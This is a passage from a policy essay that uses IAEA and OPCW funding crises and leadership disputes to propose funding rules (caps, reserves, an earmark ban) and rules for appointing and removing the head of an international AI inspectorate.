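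The relief used to be larger. The General Conference has been phasing it out since 2006, over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years depending on the category. Twenty-three countries that joined later and are not among the least developed never received it. Of the 122 members still labelled "shielded", only those in the 25-year category pay less than their full rate. Under the current timetable, they will also pay in full from about 2032.

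An AI inspectorate would need something like shielding, because most of its members would have no large data centre to inspect. But if the relief ended on a fixed date, a country's dues would rise even if it still had nothing worth inspecting. It would be fairer to tie the relief to computing capacity, so that a state pays the reduced rate until it hosts a data centre large enough to declare. The sums would be small under either rule, but a finance minister could more easily justify the second one to voters at home.

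### Gifts, and budgets that do not grow

Assessed contributions do not cover all the verification that the IAEA plans. For 2026, the IAEA lists €51.3 million of verification work and equipment as "unfunded", or 23% of the planned total of €223.7 million, and must seek voluntary contributions to pay for it. Voluntary contributions would have to cover a larger share of "other verification activities" (€5.0 million of €8.2 million), a small heading that seems to include tasks outside ordinary safeguards agreements. They would also have to cover 85% of nuclear security, which concerns theft and sabotage and is not part of safeguards.

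Donors usually choose what their gifts pay for. A donor to technical cooperation can prefer one cancer clinic to another without affecting any country's standing under a treaty, but paying for surveillance cameras in one country and not in its neighbour might affect that standing.

Gifts have become more important because the regular budget has stopped keeping up with prices. The Secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, which would have raised the budget with inflation, but members settled on zero nominal growth, which keeps it at the same number of euros. At the expected price rise of 3.8% a year, this cut about €16.8 million from the proposal for 2026 and €34.2 million from the one for 2027, or €51.0 million in all. The Secretariat found savings of €4.4 million for the same two years. The agency already had an agreed method for adjusting its budget to prices, but the Board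 recommended leaving the adjustment out.

In The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA Directors General, trace this policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors. They say the group began imposing zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s and later moved to zero nominal growth. Some of the governments that insisted on smaller budgets then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. Tilemann and Carlson name the United States as a long-standing donor of this kind and China as a newer one.

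A government can gain influence cheaply by blocking an increase in the agency's budget and making a gift instead. Under a higher budget, it would pay its share of everything, including work it cares little about. With a gift, it pays only for what it wants and earns the agency's gratitude.

The founders of an AI inspectorate could make a budget freeze harder by writing an inflation adjustment into the treaty, so that members who want a freeze have to win a vote for it. Adjusting for inflation alone would not be enough, though. The IAEA complains of growing demand after gaining 20 members in ten years, and the number of large data centres could grow much faster than the IAEA's membership has. The treaty could also tie the budget to the number of sites inspectors have to cover.

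### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

An approved budget lets the IAEA spend money, but members still have to pay their share. The agency asks for the year's dues at the start of January or within 30 days of sending the bill, whichever is later. It ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after members responded to its appeals.

The trouble returned in 2025. That November, Grossi told the Board that late dues had caused a serious liquidity problem, according to the EU (2025), whose own members had all paid in full. The following May, the EU (2026) put the outstanding contributions at €124.2 million and called the increase unprecedented. It described the sum as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, but it is 28% of the €439 million in the agency's budget papers, or a little over three months' spending.

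In June 2026 Grossi warned the Board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, and the EU (2026) noted that these included members with the largest assessments.

The two largest contributors are the United States and China. Tilemann and Carlson put their combined share at 45% and say that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. (A summary printed with their essay gives the agency's whole annual budget as $250 million, but that figure is much closer to what the two countries owe together.) Both were also behind on their payments to the United Nations in July, when the UN's controller said that the United States owed about $2 billion, including debts from past years, and China about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026).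 He added that China usually pays in instalments, which looks more like a habit than a protest, but either can leave an agency short of money for salaries.

The American case is more political. Grossi, who was running for UN secretary-general, spoke about it in Washington in August. *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying that he did not find the withholding of UN dues "illogical", since the United States pays so much and dislikes the institution's direction. He also said that assessed dues are an obligation that members must meet. He was speaking about the UN, not the IAEA, but the same reasoning would apply to any body with one very large payer.

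The IAEA did not shut down in August, as it had feared it might. It held its General Conference in September and its usual committee meetings in November. Some of the late money may have come in, or the Secretariat may have delayed paying its bills. Tilemann and Carlson described the crisis as continuing in September, and by December there was no sign that the agency's largest members had changed how they pay.

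The Statute gives the IAEA only one penalty for members that fall behind on their dues. A member loses its vote when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years, unless the General Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Tilemann and Carlson think this has been enough to deter long defaults, but it does little to stop members paying late. A member that owes €110 million a year can run up almost €220 million in debt and keep its vote, and each partial payment takes it further from the limit. The UN has a similar rule, and in January 2026 the United States could still vote in the General Assembly while owing nearly $2.2 billion, although Venezuela had lost its vote over arrears of $38 million.

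### A worse case at the chemical weapons agency

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the worldwide ban on those weapons. On 23 November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (TASS, 2026) puts the gap at about €20 million and says that she had asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027.

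By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, according to an expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million made up about two-thirds of the OPCW's funding gap. The OPCW had already spent a reserve of €8 million, enough to run it for about five weeks.

The pause was to include deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and were preparing to destroy them. Voluntary contributions pay for part of that work, but they did not exempt it from the pause, presumably because the regular budget pays the salaries of the staff who go to Syria.

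This is hard to read as an American attempt to shield anyone in Syria. In October, Stricker (2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself had credited the agencies with directly advancing US national security. Neglect or a general dislike of international bodies can lead a government to damage an inspectorate it approves of. Founders therefore need to ask more than whether the great powers will want their inspectorate to succeed.

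### Whether money has changed an inspection

Large payers can force an inspectorate to cut work by withholding dues, and donors can use earmarked gifts to decide which work it does. The evidence for these two risks is uneven.

The OPCW's December pause is a clear case of unpaid dues stopping field work, but the IAEA has no equally clear example. It used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, a higher share than in 2024, even as arrears grew. Its most visible loss of access, in Iran, has another cause. Grossi told the Board in June that inspectors had stopped all field work there in February because of the war (IAEA, 2026). They carried out one routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant around the beginning of June, around the time of his warning about money. By the General Conference in September, it was still the only one in more than six months, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's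 *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

The shortage was not necessarily harmless. Tilemann and Carlson mention the cost of rescheduling or cancelling planned activities, although they do not name an inspection that the IAEA cancelled. Salaries and benefits take 74% of the agency's operating spending, and no agency can quickly stop paying its staff. Cuts would probably fall first on travel, which takes only 4%, or €18.2 million, and is easy to cancel. But inspectors who cannot travel have to rely on cameras, remote readings and whatever the inspected state sends them.

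No comparable case shows that a donor has changed an IAEA inspection, but Tilemann and Carlson reasonably warn that voluntary funding risks giving donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. Such influence would be difficult to detect. If a donor paid for better equipment for inspections in a rival country, inspectors might find things there that they would have missed elsewhere. Every finding could be accurate even though the agency had looked harder at the donor's rival. To see such a pattern, outsiders would need a list of gifts showing the donor, purpose and country of use for each. An AI inspectorate could publish this list from its first year at almost no cost.

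There is better evidence for the risk of starving an inspectorate of money than for the risk of steering it with gifts, but steering does more harm to the credibility of a finding. Suppose inspectors catch a Chinese company in an undeclared training run. Their report would be no less believable if American dues arrived late that year, but it would be less believable if an American gift had paid for the inspection. Chinese engineers who found no fault in the measurements could still ask why nobody had looked as closely at a data centre in Texas.

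A state that withholds its contribution can also influence which inspections take place. When money runs short, someone has to choose which inspections to drop. If the head of the inspectorate chooses privately while a large contributor still owes money, the easiest inspection to drop is one of that contributor's own data centres. The founders should therefore fix the order of cuts in advance. Training courses and conferences could be cut first, and inspections of any state in arrears last.

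### What happens if two large payers withhold

Suppose an inspectorate spends its budget evenly over the year, and two states that owe 22% and 20% of it pay nothing. The 58% supplied by the other members would last about seven months (0.58 × 12), so a reserve would have to cover the remaining five.

If the treaty caps any one state's share at 10%, the two together owe 20% and the gap falls to 2.4 months. But the other members must now supply 80% of the budget where they used to supply 58%. Their dues rise by 80 ÷ 58 − 1, or about 38%. Other caps give the following results:

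| Share of each of the two largest payers | Months to cover if both withhold | Rise in everyone else's dues |
|---|---|---|
| 22% and 20% (no cap) | 5.0 | none |
| 15% each | 3.6 | 21% |
| 10% each | 2.4 | 38% |
| 5% each | 1.2 | 55% |

The sums hold only if everyone else pays on time, which was not the case at the IAEA in June 2026. They also cover only one year of withholding. Under a two-year rule like the IAEA's, the two states could withhold nearly twice as much before losing their votes, so without a cap the reserve would have to hold ten months' spending. At the IAEA, where the two largest payers owe 45% of the annual budget, one year's withholding would leave a gap of almost €200 million, or 5.4 months' spending.

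### Caps, reserves, endowments and a ban on earmarks

Under a cap, much of the extra 38% would fall on other rich countries, which have the next-largest shares. Many of them are American allies, so China could complain that a Western group paid for the inspectorate even though the American share had fallen by more than half. The allies would complain too. According to Tilemann and Carlson, Japan, South Korea and Australia already pay on time and see the two dominant members take advantage of it.

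A cap of 15% looks like a better compromise. The United States and China would pay the same dues, so neither could claim to be the agency's main owner or accuse the other of claiming it. Everyone else's dues would rise by 21%. The treaty could exempt the poorest members at very little cost, because a country paying the IAEA's minimum rate would owe only €1,000 of a €100 million budget.

In the first year of a dispute, a large enough reserve would help more than a cap. The OPCW's reserve, which covered five weeks, was far too small. The IAEA keeps a Working Capital Fund for gaps between payments, and during the crisis its Secretariat was preparing a proposal to raise it to "a more adequate level". Members should be asked for a reserve before the agency opens, while they still want something from one another, because during a shortage the request would go to the same governments that have not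 paid their dues.

The rules of the reserve matter as well as its size. The UN has had to return unspent money to its members even while waiting for other members to pay, and Guterres said this made it especially hard to keep enough cash in hand. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. An inspectorate should keep its surpluses until its reserve is full. It should also charge interest on late dues, because members may otherwise pay even later when the reserve is ample.

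An endowment would fund the inspectorate from investment income, so it would need no yearly payments. If investments return 4% a year after inflation, a budget of €100 million, somewhat more than the OPCW's, would require a fund of €2.5 billion. Members could not withhold money they had already paid. But the host country's courts could freeze the fund, and a bad year on the markets would cut the budget just as unpaid dues would.

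Members also have a legitimate reason to prefer yearly dues. If an inspectorate becomes lazy or corrupt, the budget vote is one of the few ways they can correct it. Grossi's remark about the United States reflects this, since a government that pays a quarter of the cost will expect to be heard when it is dissatisfied. The founders can preserve this check by letting members vote on the budget together while preventing any one member from cutting it alone. A full endowment would remove the joint power too, so a large reserve seems the better choice.

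A ban on earmarked gifts for inspections would remove the most damaging source of doubt, but members would have to replace the money. If the IAEA refused all voluntary contributions for verification and still wanted to do the €51.3 million of unfunded work, its safeguards dues would have to rise by about 30%. Members that refused even an adjustment for inflation would be unlikely to vote for that. A new inspectorate could adopt a ban more easily at the start, because none of its work would depend on gifts yet.

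A ban on earmarked money could still let governments give to a common pool, which the inspectorate would allocate under its published inspection plan. The treaty could limit each donor to a small percentage of the pool and fund routine inspections entirely from assessed dues. Gifts of equipment need more care, since a state may suspect that a rival has tampered with a donated device. Governments also lend experts and pay their salaries, and the ban would accomplish little if it did not cover this practice.

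Harsher penalties for arrears could support all these measures. The inspectorate could suspend a member's vote after one year of arrears, or bar a member in arrears from voting on any report about itself. But a state can leave if the penalties are too harsh. The Spokesman-Review reported that in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, agencies and commissions. If the United States withdrew from an AI inspectorate, the inspectorate would lose American dues and, more importantly, access to most of the data centres it exists to inspect. That is a reason for a large reserve and moderate penalties.

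### A levy on data centres or developers

The founders could also raise money from the owners of AI hardware, not only from governments. If data centres around the world held ten million advanced chips, a number chosen only for illustration, an annual levy of €10 per chip would raise €100 million. A company with the 30,000 chips needed for a very large training run would pay €300,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of the hardware. Income from the levy would also grow with the amount of equipment to inspect, unlike income from frozen dues or an endowment.

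A levy on computing would be fairer than national dues in one way, because the companies that create the inspection work would pay for it, but it would be much more fragile. About 90% of the income would come from the United States and China, if the estimate of cluster performance that Gomes cites is right. If their governments told companies to stop paying, the remaining income would fund the inspectorate for less than six weeks.

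The levy could also compromise the inspectors' work. If their income depended on how many chips they counted, a company accused of hiding hardware could reply that the inspectorate wanted its money. Companies would also have one more reason to declare too few chips. Collecting the charge once, when a manufacturer sells a chip, would avoid both problems, and there would be few firms to collect from because few make advanced chips. But their governments could order them to withhold payment.

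The safest version makes each government owe the money. The treaty would include computing capacity in the formula for dues, with the same 15% cap, and each government could decide whether to recover the cost from its companies. If a company refused to pay, its government would still owe the inspectorate. The two leading countries would pay less under the cap than under a pure levy, but the agency would be able to stay open if they stopped paying. As with any cap, other governments would pay the difference.

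### Letting AI companies pay directly

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to oversee AI. This is attractive because the companies have the money and can provide it without waiting for a legislature to vote. The standard objection is that the companies would be paying their own inspector.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out the IAEA too, since the states it inspects pay its dues. Domestic regulators are often funded this way as well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry it regulates. A plant owner cannot refuse the fee because it dislikes an inspector's report, and it cannot take its money to a more agreeable regulator. The objection is therefore strong only when the law leaves the payer to decide whether to pay, how much to pay or who does the inspecting.

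A voluntary industry fund fails this test. If eight large developers split the cost equally, each would supply 12.5% of the budget, and if two withheld their shares, three months of the year's budget would be missing. A company could withhold its share the same week inspectors reported a dangerous ability in its newest model. The fund would also divide the United States and China. If most of the contributors were American, Chinese officials would think American companies had bought the inspectorate. If Chinese companies joined, officials in Washington would ask whether Beijing was behind their payments.

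*An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026), a June 2026 open letter to two writers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that the company give about $1 billion to found an international verification agency. The letter acknowledges the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates, and compares it to the concern over the Gates Foundation's role as a leading funder of the World Health Organization. It proposes two safeguards. The money would stay in escrow until a set number of other contributors join, and only companies that contribute would count as legitimate frontier developers.

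The matching rule is sensible because it spares the first company from paying alone and prevents the agency from opening with a single donor. The entry requirement is much weaker. cknoll argues that broad contributions make it impossible for one donor to dominate, but the industry could still dominate as a group. The letter even offers contributors "a hand in writing the rules" to get them to join. Large companies could set a fee or a standard that smaller rivals cannot meet. Universities and groups that release free models might lose their standing because they could not pay. A developing country that wanted to build its own model would have to buy recognition from a club of foreign companies.

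The letter is more useful on the timing of the money, because a company that has made one irrevocable gift can't threaten to withhold money, as it could if it contributed every year. At a 4% return, $1 billion would yield only $40 million a year, less than half of the OPCW's budget, so that income would not make the agency independent. As a reserve, though, the $1 billion could cover the whole cost of an agency the size of the OPCW for about ten years, or fill the five-month gap in the example many times over.

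Such gifts should come from companies in several countries, including the United States and China, and should arrive before the agency hires its first inspector. The donors should get no seat on the governing body and no say in choosing inspectors, and the treaty should bar them from giving again. Even then, some governments would suspect that the companies had bought goodwill. A smaller reserve funded by member states would be easier to defend, and founders should take the companies' money only if governments will not fund one.

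## Choosing, reappointing and removing the head

If the founders protect the inspectorate's funding, a government that dislikes its findings may turn against the person who signs them. At the IAEA, that person is the Director General. Rauf (2019), drawing on his years in the office of two Directors General, explains in *The IAEA* that the head takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but must judge independently whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, even if that state has a seat on the Board. Yet the Board's 35 governments decide who gets the job and who keeps it.

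### How the IAEA fills the post

A Director General's term lasts four years, and the Statute sets no limit on the number of terms. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) sets out the timetable for appointments that the Board agreed that year. In September of the year before an appointment, the Board's chair invites governments to nominate candidates and tells them whether the incumbent is willing to stay. The Board aims to choose in June, so that the General Conference can approve the choice in September and the new term can begin in December. Starting early leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails.

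The chair first looks for a consensus, sometimes with informal straw polls. If there is none, the governors vote in secret. Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world’s top nuclear peacekeeper* describes how each ambassador drops a paper ballot into a wooden box while two lawyers stand guard. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. The last two candidates face up to three more ballots, and if neither wins two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate". The governors then vote yes, no or abstain on that candidate alone and, if that vote fails, on the other finalist. If both votes fail, the chair calls for new nominations, and the losers may stand again.

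The two-thirds majority applies only to governors who actually vote, as World Nuclear News' *Voting begins for next IAEA chief* points out, so abstentions drop out of the count. A candidate therefore wins if:

yes votes ≥ 2 × no votes

When all 35 governments vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so any 12 governments can block a candidate. If one of those 12 abstains, the other 23 votes are enough to win.

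Votes can shift quickly between ballots. In 2019 Rafael Grossi of Argentina trailed Cornel Feruta of Romania by 16 votes to 17, according to the IAEA. He led by 20 to 14 in the next ballot that the agency announced, and then won by 24 to 10. Rauf worries about what governments offer one another in the breaks between ballots. He cites a 2009 report by the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body that had heard allegations that candidates and their governments offered trips, jobs, contracts and extra donations in exchange for votes in UN agencies. He does not identify a proven case at the IAEA, but an AI inspectorate would lose nothing by adopting his remedy, which is to hold the last ballots without a break.

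### Washington against a third term

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had headed the IAEA since 1997 and wanted a third term from December 2005. Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, he had reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme there. American inspectors later confirmed this (Pomper, 2005, *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*). ElBaradei was also reluctant to call Iran's breaches non-compliance, a finding that would have sent the case to the UN Security Council.

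In December 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. According to three officials who had read the transcripts, they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. The State Department was also looking for a challenger. Its favourite, Australia's foreign minister Alexander Downer, would not stand, and the other possible candidates were from South Korea and Brazil, which the IAEA was then investigating. The United States needed the support of 11 other governments on the Board to block ElBaradei, and even Britain seemed reluctant to join.

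The United States publicly argued that nobody should head an international agency for more than two terms. Large contributors had adopted this rule in Geneva, but it did not bind the IAEA, and Secretary of State Colin Powell admitted that agencies had ignored it more often than not. The United States dropped its opposition to a third term for ElBaradei after Powell's successor, Condoleezza Rice, met him on 9 June 2005, and the Board backed him by consensus four days later.

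ElBaradei also faced serious criticism that had nothing to do with Iraq. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards official, argued in a paper for American diplomats that ElBaradei had turned a largely technical judgment on Iran into a political one. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Case Against ElBaradei* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis replies that any Director General has to manage political forces that could destroy the agency, and that some people who asked for an apolitical watchdog wanted a Western lapdog, though he does not count Carlson among them. But other governments could hardly tell honest criticism from revenge while one member was tapping the Director General's phone. A vote on reappointment invites this confusion because governments do not have to explain their votes.

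Washington could not present the two-term rule as neutral either, because Western and developing states had switched sides on it. In 1991 the Philippines, which had put the idea to the General Conference, asked the Board for a limit of two consecutive terms, complaining that all three Directors General so far had come from two Western countries, the United States and Sweden. France opposed any limit, and the Board adopted its timetable without one. By 2001 the Geneva Group of large Western contributors wanted a limit, and many developing states took its letter to ElBaradei as intimidation.

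The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2008), a secret cable that later leaked, explains the American interest in a term limit: developing states had gained influence, so the chances of always getting a head "to our liking" had fallen, and without a limit it would be very hard to remove one whom those states supported. Diplomats at the mission thought that the Board and the General Conference could introduce a limit without amending the Statute. The Joint Inspection Unit recommended one in 2012, but it was not adopted. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, promised in his campaign to serve only two terms but began a third in 2017. An AI inspectorate needs to set how long its head may serve in its founding treaty, before any government knows whom the rule will hurt.

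### One abstention in 2009

Amano, then Japan's ambassador to the IAEA, ran against Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa to succeed ElBaradei. In March 2009 he received 22 yes votes, 12 no votes and one abstention, according to the International Business Times' *Vote impasse reopens race to head U.N. atom watchdog*. This left him one vote short of the required two-thirds majority, which excludes abstentions. He would still have fallen short, at 23 to 12, if the abstaining governor had voted yes, but he would have won with 22 to 11 if one of his opponents had abstained.

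This happened in July. A Spanish candidate, Luis Echávarri, dropped out after the first ballot, and Amano then led Minty by 23 to 12 three times in a row. One of Minty's supporters abstained in the final vote, so the same 23 votes were enough to elect Amano. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), another leaked cable, records the Americans' guesses about the secret ballots. They believed that Russia and Spain had switched to Minty only to stop Amano. They suspected that India had kept a promise to help Amano in the last vote, because its ambassador went out of his way to congratulate him just before the Indian foreign minister arrived in Tokyo.

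Some diplomats feared that such a narrow win would deepen the divide between rich and developing states. Japan's incoming ambassador answered that Amano could not have won without support from developing states. That was probably true, but a second leaked American cable did more damage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*, Amano told the US ambassador that he was "solidly in the US court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. He also said he would have to make concessions to developing states, which rightly expected him to be independent.

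The cable is an American diplomat's account of a private conversation, and people who need votes often tell their backers what they want to hear. It does not prove that Amano changed a report, but it gave any government he later criticized a reason to distrust him. That government's own experts could not have resolved the doubt by checking the measurements.

### Removing the head of the chemical weapons agency

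The United States had more success at the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency. José Bustani of Brazil was its first Director-General, and members had already renewed his appointment until 2005. He angered Washington by trying to involve the OPCW in the search for chemical weapons in Iraq. American officials accused him of mismanagement and called a special meeting in April 2002, where the members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count towards the two-thirds majority, so the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the states present and only about a third of the OPCW's members.

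Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside. The judges held that members could not end a fixed term whenever they lost confidence in its holder, because that would expose officials to every political change. They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury. But the OPCW's members had found a successor within three months of his removal, so the ruling did not return him to office.

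Lawyers still disagree about how far the principle should go. *Casenote*, a journal article on the ruling, explains that the head of an international organization is an employee with a political role. An employer normally needs a reason to dismiss someone before a contract ends, whereas governments expect to be able to replace a political leader they no longer trust. For an inspectorate, the employee's protection matters more, at least where the head's findings are concerned, because a government that could dismiss the head over a finding would not need to answer the evidence.

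Such campaigns also hurt Washington. John Wolf, formerly the State Department's senior official for non-proliferation, told Linzer that campaigns others saw as spiteful had soured the atmosphere even where American concerns were legitimate. The prospect of this harm may restrain a great power a little, but it did not prevent Bustani's removal.

### Running for Secretary-General from inside the agency

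In 2026 Grossi campaigned to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General while still serving as Director General of the IAEA, where his second term runs until December 2027. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of its five permanent members could block him by vetoing the recommendation. Neither a term limit nor a secure contract would have prevented this latest problem.

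Those five governments also have strong interests in what the IAEA reports. The United States, Britain and France wanted pressure on Iran, which Russia and China defended. Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, where the IAEA had staff. An Iranian official could ask whether Grossi had the Western vetoes in mind when he wrote his reports, including the one that preceded the Board's resolution against Iran in June 2025. A Ukrainian official could ask whether he had Russia's veto in mind when he chose Ferapontov, a sanctioned Russian official, for a senior post in November 2026.

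UN rules do little about this. In 2025 the General Assembly asked candidates who hold UN posts to consider suspending that work during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. The request is not binding, and the IAEA is legally separate from the UN. Grossi stayed in his job. There was a good practical case for staying, since the agency had almost no access to Iran, was working in a war zone in Ukraine and was short of money. If he had stepped aside at the first straw poll in July, a deputy would have had to run the agency for months. Rebeca Grynspan, the Costa Rican candidate, led the UN's trade and development body, but unlike Grossi she did not have to report on whether the voters' allies had broken a treaty.

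The Council held its first secret straw poll on 30 July. In these polls, each of the 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion", and the results usually leak. A candidate needs nine "encourage" votes and no "discourage" vote from a permanent member. On 16 October, in the sixth poll, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time. Grossi, Grynspan and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each received two red "discourage" votes, according to Boston 25 News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*.

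Two weeks later Grossi came second to Grynspan, with nine votes for and four against, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Nine would have been enough without the veto. Before the ninth poll, on 20 November, Goldberg (2026), in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, still counted him among three real contenders. In the tenth, on 30 November, he fell to seven votes for and eight against. Wagenheim (2026), in *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, adds that two permanent members supported him and three opposed.

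In early December the UN Security Council had still not recommended a candidate for secretary-general. Grynspan led with 11 votes to 4, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, according to WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*. Permanent members can veto a candidate. Grossi's chances looked poor, and if he fails he will return to running the IAEA full time, judging disputes in which the governments that turned him down have a stake.

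It is impossible to tell from the votes whether he slanted any report. Three permanent members opposed him, but that does not rule out that he tried to please them. He would have had a conflict of interest even if every sentence he signed was accurate.

### One long term

The simplest way to prevent campaigns like the one against ElBaradei is to rule out reappointment. An AI inspectorate could appoint its head for a single eight-year term, the length of two IAEA terms. A limit of two four-year terms would still require a vote in the fourth year, and the head would know during the first term which governments could block a second. Ivonne Baki, a trailing candidate for Secretary-General, has proposed a single five-year term for the same reason, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

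A drawback of an eight-year term is that a poor head would stay for all of it. The Joint Inspection Unit wanted the IAEA to introduce regular performance reviews by a committee of members from different regions. An inspectorate could publish such a review of its management every two years, but the review should not be able to end the head's term, or it would in effect become a reappointment vote. Governments would also bargain harder over the first appointment, because the winner would serve longer.

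With a single eight-year term, rival powers would lose the chance to punish the head halfway through. Developing states could compete for the post every eight years, whereas two Swedish Directors General held the IAEA post for a combined 36 years. If developing states wanted a turn sooner, a six-year term would also work.

### A ban on the next job

A single term makes a conflict like Grossi's more likely, because a head who cannot stay has to think about their next job. The treaty should therefore bar the head from seeking any other international office during the term and for some years afterwards. If the ban covered only the term, a government could privately promise its support and deliver it a month after the head left.

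Such a ban would put off some able people. Grossi was 58 when the Board chose him in 2019. After an eight-year term and a five-year ban, he would have been 71 when he could next seek a post. A three-year ban would be a reasonable compromise, because few governments can credibly promise a post three years ahead. The inspectorate could pay the former head during those years. At an assumed salary of €300,000, this would cost €900,000, less than 1% of one year's budget of €100 million.

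The ban is harder to enforce, because the inspectorate's treaty cannot stop the Security Council from choosing whomever it likes. But the treaty can require its member states not to nominate or vote for a former head during the ban, and if the five permanent members join, every state with a veto will be bound. The head's contract could also make the later payments depend on compliance. The same clause should cover jobs with AI companies, which can pay far more than the UN.

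### Dismissal only for a stated cause

Members must be able to remove a head who takes bribes, falls seriously ill or refuses to do the work. The treaty should list these grounds, require evidence for them and bar members from dismissing a head because they disagree with a finding. Mismanagement is a legitimate reason for dismissal but a difficult one, because anyone who wants a head gone can find some, as the case against Bustani showed.

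Removing the head should also require the votes of two-thirds of all members, not just two-thirds of those voting yes or no. Under that rule, about 97 OPCW members would have had to vote for Bustani's removal, twice as many as did. Governments that abstained to avoid offending either side would no longer make removal easier.

An appeal does little good if it takes about a year, as Bustani's did. The treaty could suspend the head on full pay, give an independent tribunal 90 days to rule, and forbid members to choose a successor until it rules. If the tribunal found no valid cause, the head would return to work. He might then face a governing board that distrusts him and refuses to pass his budget. Members would have to live with a bad working relationship for the rest of the term, but that is better than letting them remove a head by asserting that they have lost confidence in him.

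### A majority in each camp

Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, a large enough coalition can impose a head on everyone else. A double majority would prevent this by also requiring a majority within each of the two rival groups. Suppose a governing board of 35 has 12 members aligned with the United States, 8 aligned with China and 15 aligned with neither. The American group and 12 of the 15 could elect a head without a single vote from China's side. China's group could not do the same, because even with all 15 it would have only 23 votes. A double majority would work as follows:

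| | Members | Yes votes needed | Governments that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board | 35 | 24 | 12 |
| American group | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese group | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A head elected this way would have won votes from both China's partners and America's allies. If the head then reported a hidden training run in either country, its government would find it much harder to dismiss the head as the other's candidate.

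The drawback is that four governments could block a candidate, whereas blocking one at the IAEA takes 12. China could probably find three partners, and the United States could find five. This power is weaker than the Security Council veto, which one government can use alone, but it could cause the same deadlock.

Developing states might also have little say in the choice. If the two powers agreed on a candidate, their groups would supply 20 of the 24 votes needed, and only four of the other 15 states would have to agree. The treaty could prevent this by making those 15 a third group and also requiring a majority of that group, or eight votes. It would then have to define who belongs to each group, and governments that trade with both powers would resist being labelled. Letting each state choose its group when it joins, and change it only between elections, would help, though some would choose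 whichever group gave them the most influence.

### If the post falls vacant

The UN may soon face a deadlock over its next Secretary-General. According to Wagenheim, it has no procedure for running the organization if no one has been chosen by the end of the year. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has started to talk about a caretaker. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused a second term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his time in office by three years. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died, the Assembly appointed U Thant as acting Secretary-General, although the Soviet Union had wanted three people to share the job.

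An inspectorate should not extend its outgoing head's term, because that would give the head a reason to hope for deadlock over a successor. The American diplomats who discussed term limits in 2008 worried that ElBaradei might re-enter the race in this way, although they had no sign that he wanted to. Instead, the members should choose a deputy as stand-in on the day they elect the head, by the same double majority. The stand-in would take over automatically if the head died, fell ill, was suspended or reached the end of the term. The inspectorate would have to announce the change at once. When Amano died in July 2019, the IAEA kept his death secret for four days, according to Mining Weekly.

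The acting head needs full authority to order inspections and sign adverse reports. Otherwise, a state that expected to be caught could protect itself by blocking every candidate for permanent head. Senior appointments and reorganizations can wait for the permanent head. The acting head should also be ineligible for the permanent post. Feruta ran the IAEA as acting Director General while competing for the job in 2019, so the states on the Board of Governors were deciding whether to appoint him while he oversaw their compliance.

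The acting head's authority should last until a successor takes office, because a fixed end date would reward whoever was delaying the appointment. But a group that liked the acting head might then prolong the deadlock. To discourage this, members could approve a second deputy in advance, who would take over after a year if the post were still vacant. Failure to elect a candidate would be less dangerous if the work continued under someone both sides had already accepted.

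### Nationality and a career in an AI company

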